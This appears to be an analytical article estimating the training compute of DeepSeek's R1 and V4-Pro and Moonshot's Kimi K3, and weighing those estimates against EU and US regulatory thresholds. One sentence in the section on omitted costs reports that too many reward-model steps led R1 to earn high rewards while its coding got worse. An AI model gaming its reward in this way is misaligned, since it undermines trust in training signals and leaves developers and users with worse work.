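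DeepSeek spent more than two-thirds of the hours on R1-Zero, but R1 was not trained from its weights. R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek used it to write example solutions, cleaned these up with V3 and human annotators, and fine-tuned the V3 base model on them. After a round of reinforcement learning, the resulting model wrote about 600,000 reasoning samples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 samples of other kinds, fine-tuned the original V3 base model on the whole set, and finished with 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning.

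The first step on the direct path from V3's base to R1 is fine-tuning on 804,745 samples with an average of 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. Two or three passes over this set would train on 8.6 to 12.9 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that takes 1.9 to 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of V3's pre-training compute. At the speed of V3's pre-training, this would take about 2,000 GPU hours, so nearly all of the other 39,000 hours in the R1 row probably went to reinforcement learning.

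An analyst who counts only the operations that changed R1's released weights would leave out the compute used for R1-Zero. The stricter accounting that includes synthetic data would count it, because R1-Zero's answers shaped R1's training data. DeepSeek's total includes it.

### From hours to operations

At the H800's peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second in BF16, 147,000 hours could yield at most 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 16% of V3's 3.3 × 10^24. This limit holds if the hours are right and the chips worked mainly in BF16. The real figure must be much lower, because reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch weights and stored context from memory to do a small amount of arithmetic.

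How poorly reinforcement learning uses GPUs is uncertain. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI study of developers' budgets, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed a utilization of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training on the same chips. Applied to R1's hours, the first range gives 2.6 × 10^22 to 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP and the second 5 × 10^21 to 5 × 10^22. R1's post-training therefore used between 0.2% and 3% as many FLOP as V3's pre-training, although it took 5.5% as many GPU hours.

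Token counts give a second estimate of R1-Zero's training compute. DeepSeek reported 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or 5.3 million answers in total. It plotted the average answer length but did not state it. Epoch AI read an average of about 4,000 tokens from the earlier version of that plot. At that length, R1-Zero generated about 21 billion tokens, which would take 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP at 8N per token or 9.5 × 10^21 at 12N. The 101,000 GPU-hours then imply a utilization between 1.8% and 2.6%, which fits the range in Denain and Wu's appendix but not the one in their text.

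Such low utilization is plausible given how the run worked. Each round produced 8,192 answers, enough for 16 training steps, so the whole run had 650 rounds of about 18 minutes. Training on a round's answers began only after the round ended, so the cluster had to wait for the few answers that were much longer than the rest. DeepSeek capped answers at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 after that. At 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to users according to Epoch AI, an answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes, while an average one takes 80 seconds. DeepSeek sped up generation specifically to shorten this wait. The chips also did little useful arithmetic while each model was moved out of GPU memory at the end of its phase and the next one was loaded.

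DeepSeek's fine-tuning data also supports this explanation. The reasoning part contains about 4 billion tokens, and creating the data took 5,000 GPU hours, so each GPU produced more than 200 tokens per second, not counting the wrong answers DeepSeek discarded. In the R1-Zero run, each GPU averaged fewer than 60 tokens per second, including the time spent on updates and waiting.

The count of answers may be too high, however. DeepSeek said that the 10,400 steps made 1.6 passes over the questions. At 32 questions per step, that implies a set of 208,000 questions, but the report lists only 80,000 to 90,000 reasoning problems for reinforcement learning. If the 1.6 passes and the smaller set are both right, R1-Zero wrote about 2.3 million answers, and the FLOP count should be less than half as large. Alternatively, the training may have used questions that the report doesn't list. Either way,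 the compute is a fraction of a percent of V3's, but the discrepancy matters to anyone who needs R1-Zero's compute to within a factor of two.

R1's reported GPU-hours have less support than V3's, because for R1 there is only a cluster size, a duration and their product. Peer review at *Nature* improved the paper, and *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* in Scientific American quotes one reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, welcoming the precedent. But peer reviewers do not normally see a company's cluster logs. US officials have also told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100 chips obtained after the export controls, while Nvidia said that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The two chips are equally fast in the number formats used here, so the dispute matters mainly for estimates of how many chips the company has.

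### What the price leaves out

The largest omission from the $294,000 figure is the cost of training V3, R1's base model. R1 could not have learned much by trial and error without a base model that already solved some of the problems, because a model that never gets an answer right never earns a reward. Adding V3's final run at the same rental price brings the total to $5.87 million. Scientific American reported that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million. Reuters instead set the $294,000 beside a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "foundational model training" had cost much more than $100 million, although DeepSeek's figure excludes that stage.

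The price also excludes earlier experiments. DeepSeek said that it prepared for R1 by training a smaller model of 30 billion parameters on A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, and that the results gave it the confidence to scale up. It did not report the GPU hours for this work. Developers use such experiments to find out which reward rules and settings work. The report describes several mistakes that could have wasted a large run, such as a poorly chosen limit on the size of updates, which made training unstable, and too many steps with a reward model, which led R1 to earn high rewards while its coding got worse. DeepSeek may have learned some of these lessons on the small model and some on the large one. The table has no line for failed runs at full size, if there were any.

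The table also leaves out salaries, the annotators who rewrote and checked the example solutions, and apparently the six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's data and released alongside it. These were existing Qwen and Llama models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek fine-tuned each of them for two to three passes over the same 800,000 samples. Applying the 6ND rule to their combined parameter count, about 132 billion, gives 0.7 to 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP, as much as the estimate for the whole of R1-Zero. Yet at an ordinary training utilization of 35%, the fine-tuning would have taken only 6,000 to 8,000 GPU hours, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero.

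This comparison shows that a ratio of GPU hours is a poor guide to FLOP when one of the training runs is reinforcement learning. GPU hours are the better measure for a budget, since a chip costs the same to rent whether it is computing or idle. Laws that set thresholds in FLOP, and databases that record it, need the FLOP count.

### Epoch AI's outside estimate

Before DeepSeek published the hours, Epoch AI estimated the compute of R1-Zero from the first version of the paper. It used the same 8 FLOP per active parameter per token described above, but derived it differently. It counted 4 FLOP for generating each token, because V3's attention takes a lot of compute, and 4 for the backward pass, assuming that training could reuse the forward pass. The paper's figures showed about 8,000 steps and answers of about 4,000 tokens. They did not show how many answers the model generated at each step,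 so Epoch AI used the settings from earlier DeepSeek research, 1,024 questions with 64 answers each.

| | Epoch AI, early 2025 | DeepSeek's later disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Tokens, at 4,000 per answer | 2.1 trillion | 21 billion |
| FLOP, at 8 per active parameter | 6.1 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^21 |
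| H800 hours | about 490,000 | 101,000 |
| Cost at $2 an hour | about $1 million | $202,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate of 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP was about 100 times too high, and nearly all of the error comes from assuming too many answers per step. Even if every answer had reached the disclosed maximum length, R1-Zero would have generated only 211 billion tokens, a tenth of what Epoch AI assumed. The GPU hours are also inconsistent with the estimate, since that much computation in 101,000 hours would have required 170% of the H800's peak speed in BF16.

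Epoch AI's cost estimate for R1-Zero was only five times too high. It had assumed that reinforcement learning would use the chips as well as V3's pre-training had, which it put at 23% of the FP8 peak, but R1-Zero reached only a little over 1%, about 20 times less. Overestimating utilization lowered the cost estimate, which offset most of the effect of overestimating the FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for all of R1's post-training was also about $1 million, 3.4 times the disclosed total.

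Epoch AI had named the batch size as its biggest uncertainty, but it considered an alternative that differed only by a factor of two, and the real difference was a factor of 128. It checked its estimate against the price DeepSeek charged customers for V3's output, at which 2 trillion tokens would have cost between $600,000 and $2.2 million. This appeared to support the estimate, but the check relied on the same 2 trillion tokens, so it could not have revealed a mistake in that number. Epoch AI also calculated that reinforcement learning would cost as much as pre-training only if utilization fell to about 5%, which it considered unrealistic, but the true utilization was probably even lower. Epoch AI was still right that R1's reinforcement learning cost far less than V3's pre-training, because the training generated so few answers.

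Epoch AI does not seem to have revised the figure. In April 2026, its *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) still gave R1's training compute as 4 × 10^24 FLOP. This is the rounded sum of V3's 3.3 × 10^24 and the old reinforcement learning estimate of 6.1 × 10^23. Using the disclosed hours and steps instead would leave the total at about 3.3 × 10^24. The change hardly matters for the total, but it lowers reinforcement learning from 18% of pre-training compute to about 0.2%. A reader who started a trend from the old share would conclude that reinforcement learning was already a large part of training compute in early 2025.

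### A growing share

Reinforcement learning's small share of R1's training compute is a poor guide to later models, since developers had only just begun to scale this kind of training. Some experimental evidence suggests that the share should rise as compute budgets grow. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on chess in three stages: pre-training on human games, fine-tuning on example reasoning, and reinforcement learning on puzzles with known solutions. They stopped pre-training at different points and used the rest of a fixed budget for reinforcement learning to find the best split. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. Extra pre-training helps more at first, because a weak model has little to build on, but its returns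 diminish.

The percentages shouldn't be applied to models like R1, which has about 1,800 times as many active parameters and deals with far more than chess. The result also depends on how many attempts the models get. When Shen and colleagues gave them 16 attempts at a puzzle instead of one, extra pre-training was often the better use of compute.

Chinese developers' own figures show growth, at least in GPU hours. MiniMax reported in June 2025 that the reinforcement learning of its M1 model took three weeks on 512 H800s, at a rental cost of $534,700. That is about 258,000 GPU hours, 2.5 times as many as R1-Zero took and 1.8 times as many as all of R1's post-training. The cost again excludes the base model. At the 1% to 10% utilization in Denain and Wu's appendix, the run would have taken 9 × 10^21 to 9 × 10^22 FLOP.

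In December 2025, DeepSeek said that its post-training budget for DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model in the same line, was more than 10% of the pre-training cost, which is at least about double R1's share. DeepSeek did not break the budget down into hours or tokens, and "more than 10%" sets no upper limit, so outsiders cannot convert it into a FLOP count. If the cost is measured in GPU hours and pre-training reached 35% utilization, as V3's did, post-training for 10% as many hours at 5% to 20% utilization would add between 1.4% and 5.7% to the pre-training FLOP. For most purposes, an addition of that size is negligible given the uncertainty of the pre-training estimate. It could matter for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose estimated pre-training compute is just below a legal threshold.

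## DeepSeek-V4-Pro: an estimate just below the EU's 10^25 threshold

DeepSeek released preview versions of two mixture-of-experts models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, in April 2026. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the parameter and token counts for both, so the 6ND rule is quick to apply.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6ND estimate |
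|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and it places extra duties on the developer of such a model. The estimate for V4-Pro is 3.1% below that threshold. Outside estimates are rarely that precise, and even Epoch AI's most confident label allows for a factor-of-3 error.

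DeepSeek rounded both inputs. If the true active parameters lie between 48.5 and 49.5 billion and the true token count between 32.5 and 33.5 trillion, the rule gives between 9.46 and 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP. Rounding alone therefore can't put V4-Pro above 10^25, but several factors the rule leaves out can.

### The inputs and the missing hardware figures

The layer settings in the report support the 49 billion. V4-Pro has 61 layers and represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, the same as V3. Each layer has one shared expert, which processes every token, and 384 routed experts, of which the router picks 6 per token. Each expert has three 7,168 × 3,072 matrices, or 66 million weights, so the seven experts that process a token have 462 million weights per layer and 28.2 billion across all layers. The attention matrices add about 19 billion and the output head 0.9 billion. With the router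 and other small parts, the total is about 48.6 billion, or 49.5 billion with the embedding table. DeepSeek's figure is between the two, as it was for V3.

No similar evidence supports the figure of 33 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't disclose the number or type of training chips, the GPU hours or the total FLOP. At the 35% utilization that the 6ND rule implied for V3, the run would have taken about 7.8 million H800 hours, nearly three times as many as V3, but DeepSeek has published no figure to compare this with. The type of chip is also uncertain. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for some of the training, but Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) concluded in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that the evidence doesn't establish that they were used for any of the pre-training.

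### What compressed attention changes

The 6ND rule leaves out the compute used to compare tokens in attention, which grows with sequence length. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on sequences of 4,096 tokens. For V4, it started at about 4,000 tokens and increased the length to 16,000, then 64,000 and finally 1 million. With V3's form of attention, million-token sequences would have made the omitted compute about 35 times as large as the compute the rule counts.

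V4 avoids this by compressing what it stores about earlier tokens, alternating between two methods through most of its layers. Compressed sparse attention keeps one entry for every four tokens, and a small indexer picks the 1,024 entries that seem most relevant to the current token. Heavily compressed attention keeps one entry for every 128 tokens and uses all of them. Both methods also use the last 128 tokens uncompressed.

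Each comparison takes more compute in V4-Pro than in V3, but V4-Pro makes far fewer of them. It has 128 attention heads with 512 numbers each, and every entry serves as both key and value, so comparing a token with one entry and adding up the results takes 262,144 FLOP in each layer's forward pass. V3 needs 81,920 FLOP for a pair of tokens. The table applies the report's layer settings to training on sequences that each contain a single long document. It excludes masked positions, and the weights take 294 billion FLOP per token at every length.

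| Sequence length | Attention between tokens, billion FLOP per token | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 19 | 6% |
| 16,000 | 56 | 19% |
| 64,000, with the indexer | 49 | 17% |
| 1 million, with the indexer | 323 | 110% |

The drop between sequence lengths of 16,000 and 64,000 comes from the indexer. DeepSeek first trained with dense attention, in which each token uses all the compressed entries, and began selecting 1,024 of them at a length of 64,000. At a million tokens, the indexer accounts for most of the compute because it still has to score every entry before selecting any.

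Compression therefore makes the 6ND rule much more accurate for V4 than it would otherwise be. At the shortest length, the rule is also more accurate for V4 than for V3, where the same part was 14%. But 6% is still twice the gap between the V4-Pro estimate and the EU's 10^25 threshold.

The actual addition depends on details that DeepSeek has not published. DeepSeek packed several documents into each sequence and masked them from one another, so a token in a short document attends to few entries, however long the sequence is. This lowers the figures in the table. The minimum is about 2%, because nearly every token uses the full window of 128 uncompressed tokens. DeepSeek also did not say how many tokens it processed at each length. If it had trained on 1 trillion of the 33 trillion tokens as million-token documents, those alone would have added 3.3%.

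*DeepSeek-V4* also reports that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as many FLOP as V3.2 to generate a token. This figure isn't useful for estimating training compute because it covers only text generation and is expressed in FP8 equivalents, which give less weight to the indexer's FP4 arithmetic. An analyst who counts FLOP for legal purposes has to count all formats equally.

### Other pre-training work outside the rule

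Like V3, V4 has an extra module for multi-token prediction. In V4-Pro, this module has about 1.8 billion active weights, and training it on 33 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 3.7% of the 6ND estimate, and adding it would by itself bring the total to 10.06 × 10^24 FLOP.

Analysts normally ignore the optimizer, which turns gradients into changes to the weights, because it takes so little arithmetic. But DeepSeek trained most of V4 with a newer optimizer called Muon, which puts each weight matrix through ten rounds of matrix multiplication at every step. This includes the matrices of experts that few tokens in the batch used, so the amount of arithmetic depends on all 1.6 trillion parameters. Because a step processed at most 94.4 million tokens, the run must have had at least 350,000 steps. In total, the optimizer used roughly 9 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1% of the 6ND estimate.

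DeepSeek also repeated some work. When the training error jumped, its software rolled the model back a short way and temporarily switched to a more stable mode. This mode used an additional forward pass to work out in advance which experts each token would use, which made training about 20% slower during those periods. DeepSeek did not publish the number of rollbacks but described the overall overhead as negligible. Adding 3% to the training compute would have required repeating about 1 trillion tokens, or nearly 11,000 of the largest batches, so rollbacks probably don't matter much for the threshold.

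Adding multi-token prediction, the optimizer and between 2% and 6% for attention gives 10.4 to 10.8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. The lower end stays just above 10^25 even if DeepSeek rounded up the parameter and token counts. V4-Pro therefore probably crossed the EU's threshold in pre-training, although the simple rule puts it below. Confidence in this should be moderate, since the additions are calculated from layer settings and DeepSeek has published no measured speed to confirm them. For V3, the same kind of count came within 1% of DeepSeek's own figure for FLOP per token.

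### Specialists and the model that learns from them

DeepSeek changed its post-training for V4. It trained R1 and V3.2 directly with reinforcement learning, but the released V4 models learned from other versions of V4 that had been trained that way.

DeepSeek first trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding, using software tools and following instructions. For each one, it fine-tuned the base model on examples from that area and then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO, the algorithm it had used for R1. It also trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, with different limits and penalties on answer length. Where no program could check an answer, the model being trained graded answers against written criteria, and DeepSeek trained it to grade well at the same time.

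Next, DeepSeek merged the specialists into one model by on-policy distillation. The final model, called the student, generates an answer to a question. A specialist in that area, called the teacher, then calculates the probability it would have given each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary at every position in the answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers for each student. The method is called on-policy because the student learns from text it generated itself, including its mistakes, rather than from the teacher's answers.

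If the teachers are the same size as the student, this last stage takes an estimated 10N FLOP per token: 2N for the student to generate the token, 2N for a teacher to process it, and 6N for the student to train on it. The total would be much higher if every teacher scored every token, but DeepSeek sorted the training samples by teacher, which suggests that each sample had only one.

DeepSeek published no step counts, answer lengths or token counts for any of this, and as with R1, an analyst can't recover them from the weights. The download contains only the student model, and an analyst can't tell from its weights how many specialists it learned from.

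At 8N per token, as in the estimate for R1-Zero, post-training would take about 760 billion tokens to fill the gap to 10^25, 36 times as many as R1-Zero probably generated. Split among eleven specialists, that is 69 billion each, or about three times R1-Zero's number, which seems well within reach for a company training models to carry out long tasks with tools. Cost figures also suggest that post-training could fill the gap. If V4-Pro's post-training cost 10% as much as its pre-training, the minimum DeepSeek gave for V3.2, it would add 1.4% to 5.7% to the FLOP on the assumptions used for V3.2. That range includes the 3.1% needed to reach 10^25.

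Post-training can improve a model without changing its compute estimate. At the end of July 2026, DeepSeek published the weights of V4-Flash-0731. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham report that it has the same size and architecture as the April preview and that its improvements come from additional post-training. The 6ND rule gives 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for both versions. In April, V4-Flash scored 56.9% on Terminal Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, and V4-Pro scored 67.9%. DeepSeek says the July version of V4-Flash is substantially better than the V4-Pro preview on several agent and coding benchmarks, though these cover only the kind of task that the extra training was probably for. If the claim is right, post-training that outsiders cannot measure more than made up for V4-Pro's fourfold advantage in pre-training compute on those tasks.

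### What the EU law presumes and what counts

Under the AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total is presumed to have such capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. Above this threshold, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and attack. An open-weight developer also loses the exemptions from some documentation duties that the Act gives to open-source models.

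The recital that counts synthetic data and fine-tuning gives them only as examples. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) give more detail. They don't bind developers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a general rule, they say a provider should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, particularly compute that directly contributed to updating its parameters. The total therefore includes post-training, multi-token prediction, attention and the optimizer.

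The provider counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, including samples it discarded, unless the data is public. If it generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, all 100 count because it needed all of them to find the 10. Much of reinforcement learning works similarly.

The general rule has several exceptions. A provider can leave out the compute used for evaluations, safety testing, and research that helped only by teaching its staff something, such as small trial runs. It can also leave out the training of reward models, the recomputation of intermediate results to save memory, and the training of the parent models in distillation, "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model".

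This last exception seems to fit V4's specialists exactly. They are the parents and the released model is the student, so DeepSeek could argue that none of the specialists' reinforcement learning counts. If DeepSeek had instead merged the specialists by averaging their weights, the compute used to train them would count under the guidelines. The distinction is hard to justify, since in both cases the final model gets its abilities from the same training. It also leaves open the gap that Casper and colleagues wanted to close by proposing to count everything upstream of the final system.

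The argument could fail, because elsewhere in the same document the European Commission describes everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle, not as the creation of new models. On that reading, the specialists are stages of V4-Pro, and their reinforcement learning directly updated V4-Pro's parameters. The wording about a parent that coincides with the model suggests the exception still applies, but a court could weigh the two passages differently.

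| Compute | Whether it counts | Amount for V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training by the 6ND rule | Yes | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Multi-token prediction | Yes | about 0.36 × 10^24 |
| Attention between tokens | Yes | probably 0.2 to 0.6 × 10^24 |
| Optimizer | Yes | about 0.09 × 10^24 |
| Distillation into the final model | Yes | undisclosed |
| Non-public synthetic data, with discarded samples | Yes | undisclosed |
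| Training the specialists | Apparently not | undisclosed |
| Training reward models, research experiments, evaluations, recomputation | No | undisclosed |

If the specialists don't count toward the total, post-training can still add to it through the student's own distillation. At 10N per token, distillation alone would need about 610 billion tokens to fill the gap, which is a lot for one model. So the pre-training operations that the 6ND rule misses are stronger evidence than reinforcement learning that V4-Pro exceeded the threshold.

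### The annex's two methods and the 30% margin

In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission accepts both methods that Epoch AI uses, one based on hardware and the other on the model's architecture. All operations count equally, whatever their precision, so the FP4 arithmetic in V4's indexer counts in full.

The worked example for hardware is a language model trained for 370,000 H100 hours. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilization of 50%, the top of the range that Epoch AI considers typical, the estimate is 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The same calculation for V3's 2.664 million GPU hours would give 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth more than the fullest count of V3's operations without masked positions. A developer can make a better estimate from its own logs, but outside analysts have no GPU-hour figure for V4.

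For the architecture method, the annex gives the formula 6 × P × D, where P is the total number of parameters, but only for dense models. Using it for V4-Pro would give 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, 33 times too much. For other designs, the provider multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass, including operations in parts that have no weights.

A footnote lets a provider ignore attention between tokens in a dense model if the model has many more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. For a context of a million tokens, that is about 87,000 parameters. Every modern language model meets this condition, even one in which attention takes as much arithmetic as the weights, so it doesn't help with an estimate this close to the threshold.

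The provider's estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in its own best judgement. An estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 would meet this standard for any true value between 6.8 and 12.6 × 10^24, a range that includes every total suggested here. The guidelines don't move the threshold by the same margin, so a provider could report an acceptable estimate below it for a model that was actually above it. The guidelines deal with this partly by requiring providers to document their assumptions and to keep monitoring compute if the first estimate falls short. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, who applied the 6ND rule to another Chinese model, treat their result as an order-of-magnitude estimate. That is sensible for outsiders, and it means that no outside estimate can prove which side of the threshold V4-Pro is on.

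### Who must notify

The duty to notify falls on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever that company is based. A provider outside the EU must first appoint a representative inside it. Offering the weights for download in the course of a commercial activity can count as placing a model on the market, even if the download is free. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that providers of open-source models with systemic risk must notify too.

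A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers have to plan large runs and set aside chips for them, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training begins, including later stages, and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds 10^25. A company that planned a run of 9.7 × 10^24 and knew that distillation and fine-tuning would follow would have had good reason to expect a close result. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain the method, which is more than DeepSeek has published.

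Later training by the same provider is part of the same model's lifecycle, so the extra post-training of V4-Flash-0731 adds to V4-Flash's total, which is still far below the threshold. The same would apply to an updated V4-Pro, which DeepSeek was expected to release after V4-Flash-0731. If the V4-Pro preview was under 10^25, even a modest amount of further training could push the updated model over.

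A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model nevertheless lacks high-impact capabilities. DeepSeek could cite its own statement that V4-Pro's reasoning results suggest it trails the best models by about 3 to 6 months. If V4-Pro were only slightly above the threshold, that could also help, because the Commission takes into account how far a model exceeds it. The burden of proof is on the provider, however, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if it judges that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

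A compute estimate can't show whether DeepSeek or any other Chinese developer has notified the Commission. Developers don't have to announce a notification, so a company's silence is weak evidence either way. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and an entry there would be the clearest public sign. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Both V4 models came out after the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, so they don't get the transition period that older models such as V3 have until August 2027.

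### The American line at 10^26

US rules have used a threshold ten times higher. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws still use the threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, applies to models above 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Its strictest requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold.

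V4-Pro is far below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. To reach it, post-training and everything else outside the 6ND rule would have to take more than nine times as much compute as the rule gives for pre-training. The uncertainties that determine whether V4-Pro exceeds the EU's threshold therefore make no difference in California. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham argue that fixed compute thresholds become less informative about capability as developers adopt designs that activate only a small part of the model. V4-Pro illustrates this, since a dense model with the same 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on the same tokens, would have taken 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP and passed both thresholds. The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy, and it can change the EU's threshold without a new law.

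## Kimi K3: public weights without a confirmed token count

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. Moonshot released the weights eleven days later. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, about twice V4-Pro's active count. The 6ND rule gives 6 × 104 billion, or 6.24 × 10^11 FLOP, per training token, but outsiders can't calculate the total because they don't know how many tokens Moonshot used.

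Moonshot described K3 in two documents with the same title. The announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), has more than 30 benchmark results but no token count, GPU hours or FLOP. It mentions Nvidia's H200 chip only as the hardware for a programming test, so analysts can't use it for the hardware method either. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), has no token count. A year earlier, *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on K3's predecessor, stated in its abstract that K2 was pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens.

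Other writers also treat K3's token count as missing. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, whose article appeared a few days after the technical report, state that Moonshot has not disclosed K3's training corpus. In *Kimi K3*, an independent software version of the model, Rots (2026) notes that Moonshot's training data is proprietary and unavailable. Rots's note is weaker evidence because a developer can keep its data private and still publish a token count, as Moonshot did for K2. The case that K3's count is undisclosed is fairly good, but it rests mainly on one second-hand statement.

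### The 104 billion active parameters

The number of active parameters is much better established. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper that compares the designs of recent models, lists K3 as having 104 billion active parameters and using 16 of its 896 experts per token. Rots rebuilt the model's layers from the technical report, without the trained weights, and counted 2.778 trillion total parameters and 104.1 billion active ones. Moonshot's table gives 2.78 trillion and 104.2 billion.

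Before Moonshot released the weights, a DeepLearning.AI article, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, estimated 50 billion active parameters, about half the true figure. The article doesn't show the calculation, but the estimate probably treats every parameter as part of an expert, since 16 of 896 experts is 1 in 56, and 2.8 trillion divided by 56 is exactly 50 billion.

The two totals from Rots show how many parameters that shortcut misses. If R is the number of parameters in the routed experts and S is the number everywhere else, then

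R + S = 2,778 billion, and R ÷ 56 + S = 104.1 billion.

Solving these equations gives about 2,722 billion parameters in the routed experts and 55 billion outside them. Each token uses 49 billion of the routed-expert parameters and all of the others. More than half of K3's active parameters are therefore in parts that every token passes through, such as attention, the router and two shared experts.

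The same shortcut would have caused a smaller error for K2, which sends each token to 8 of 384 experts. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 1.04 trillion total and 32.6 billion active parameters for K2. By the same algebra, only about 11 billion parameters are outside the routed experts, so dividing the total by 48 would give 22 billion active parameters, a third too low.

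K3's experts are also small for a model of this size. The software shortens each token's list of 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before passing it to the experts, a design that Moonshot calls LatentMoE. The 2,722 billion parameters, spread over the 92 layers that have experts, come to 33 million per expert, half as many as in V4-Pro. Moonshot could therefore add many more experts without adding much computation per token.

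### The estimate for different token counts

With N settled, the estimate depends on D alone. Each additional trillion tokens adds 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Training tokens | Where the number comes from | 6ND estimate for K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | K2's pre-training | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 16 trillion | Needed to reach the EU's threshold | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 33 trillion | V4-Pro's pre-training | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
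| 35 trillion | LongCat-2.0, a model from the Chinese company Meituan | 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 160 trillion | Needed to reach the American threshold | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |

K3 probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP. If Moonshot used only as many tokens as for K2, the estimate would be 3% below that threshold, and the operations that the rule omits would probably raise the total above it, as they probably did for V4-Pro. To stay clearly below the threshold, Moonshot would have had to train K3 on fewer tokens than K2, which seems unlikely for a model with three times as many active parameters. A total above 10^26 is also unlikely, since it would require more than 160 trillion tokens, over four times the largest count in the table.

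The omitted operations could be larger for K3 than for V3, because Moonshot trained K3 on very long sequences. According to Rots, Moonshot pre-trained K3 in four stages, with sequences of about 8,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million tokens. Of K3's 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of earlier tokens, so its computation per token doesn't grow with sequence length. The other 24 use a version of V3's multi-head latent attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones.

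If each comparison takes as many operations as in V3 and every sequence is a single long document, comparing tokens in the 24 layers would add roughly 4% to the compute for the weights at 8,000 tokens, 31% at 64,000, 124% at 256,000 and nearly 500% at 1 million. The actual additions are smaller, because Moonshot packed several documents into each sequence and kept them separate. But a trillion tokens of million-token documents would add 3 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as K2's entire pre-training. To estimate K3's compute to within about 10%, an analyst would therefore need the number of tokens at each document length as well as the total.

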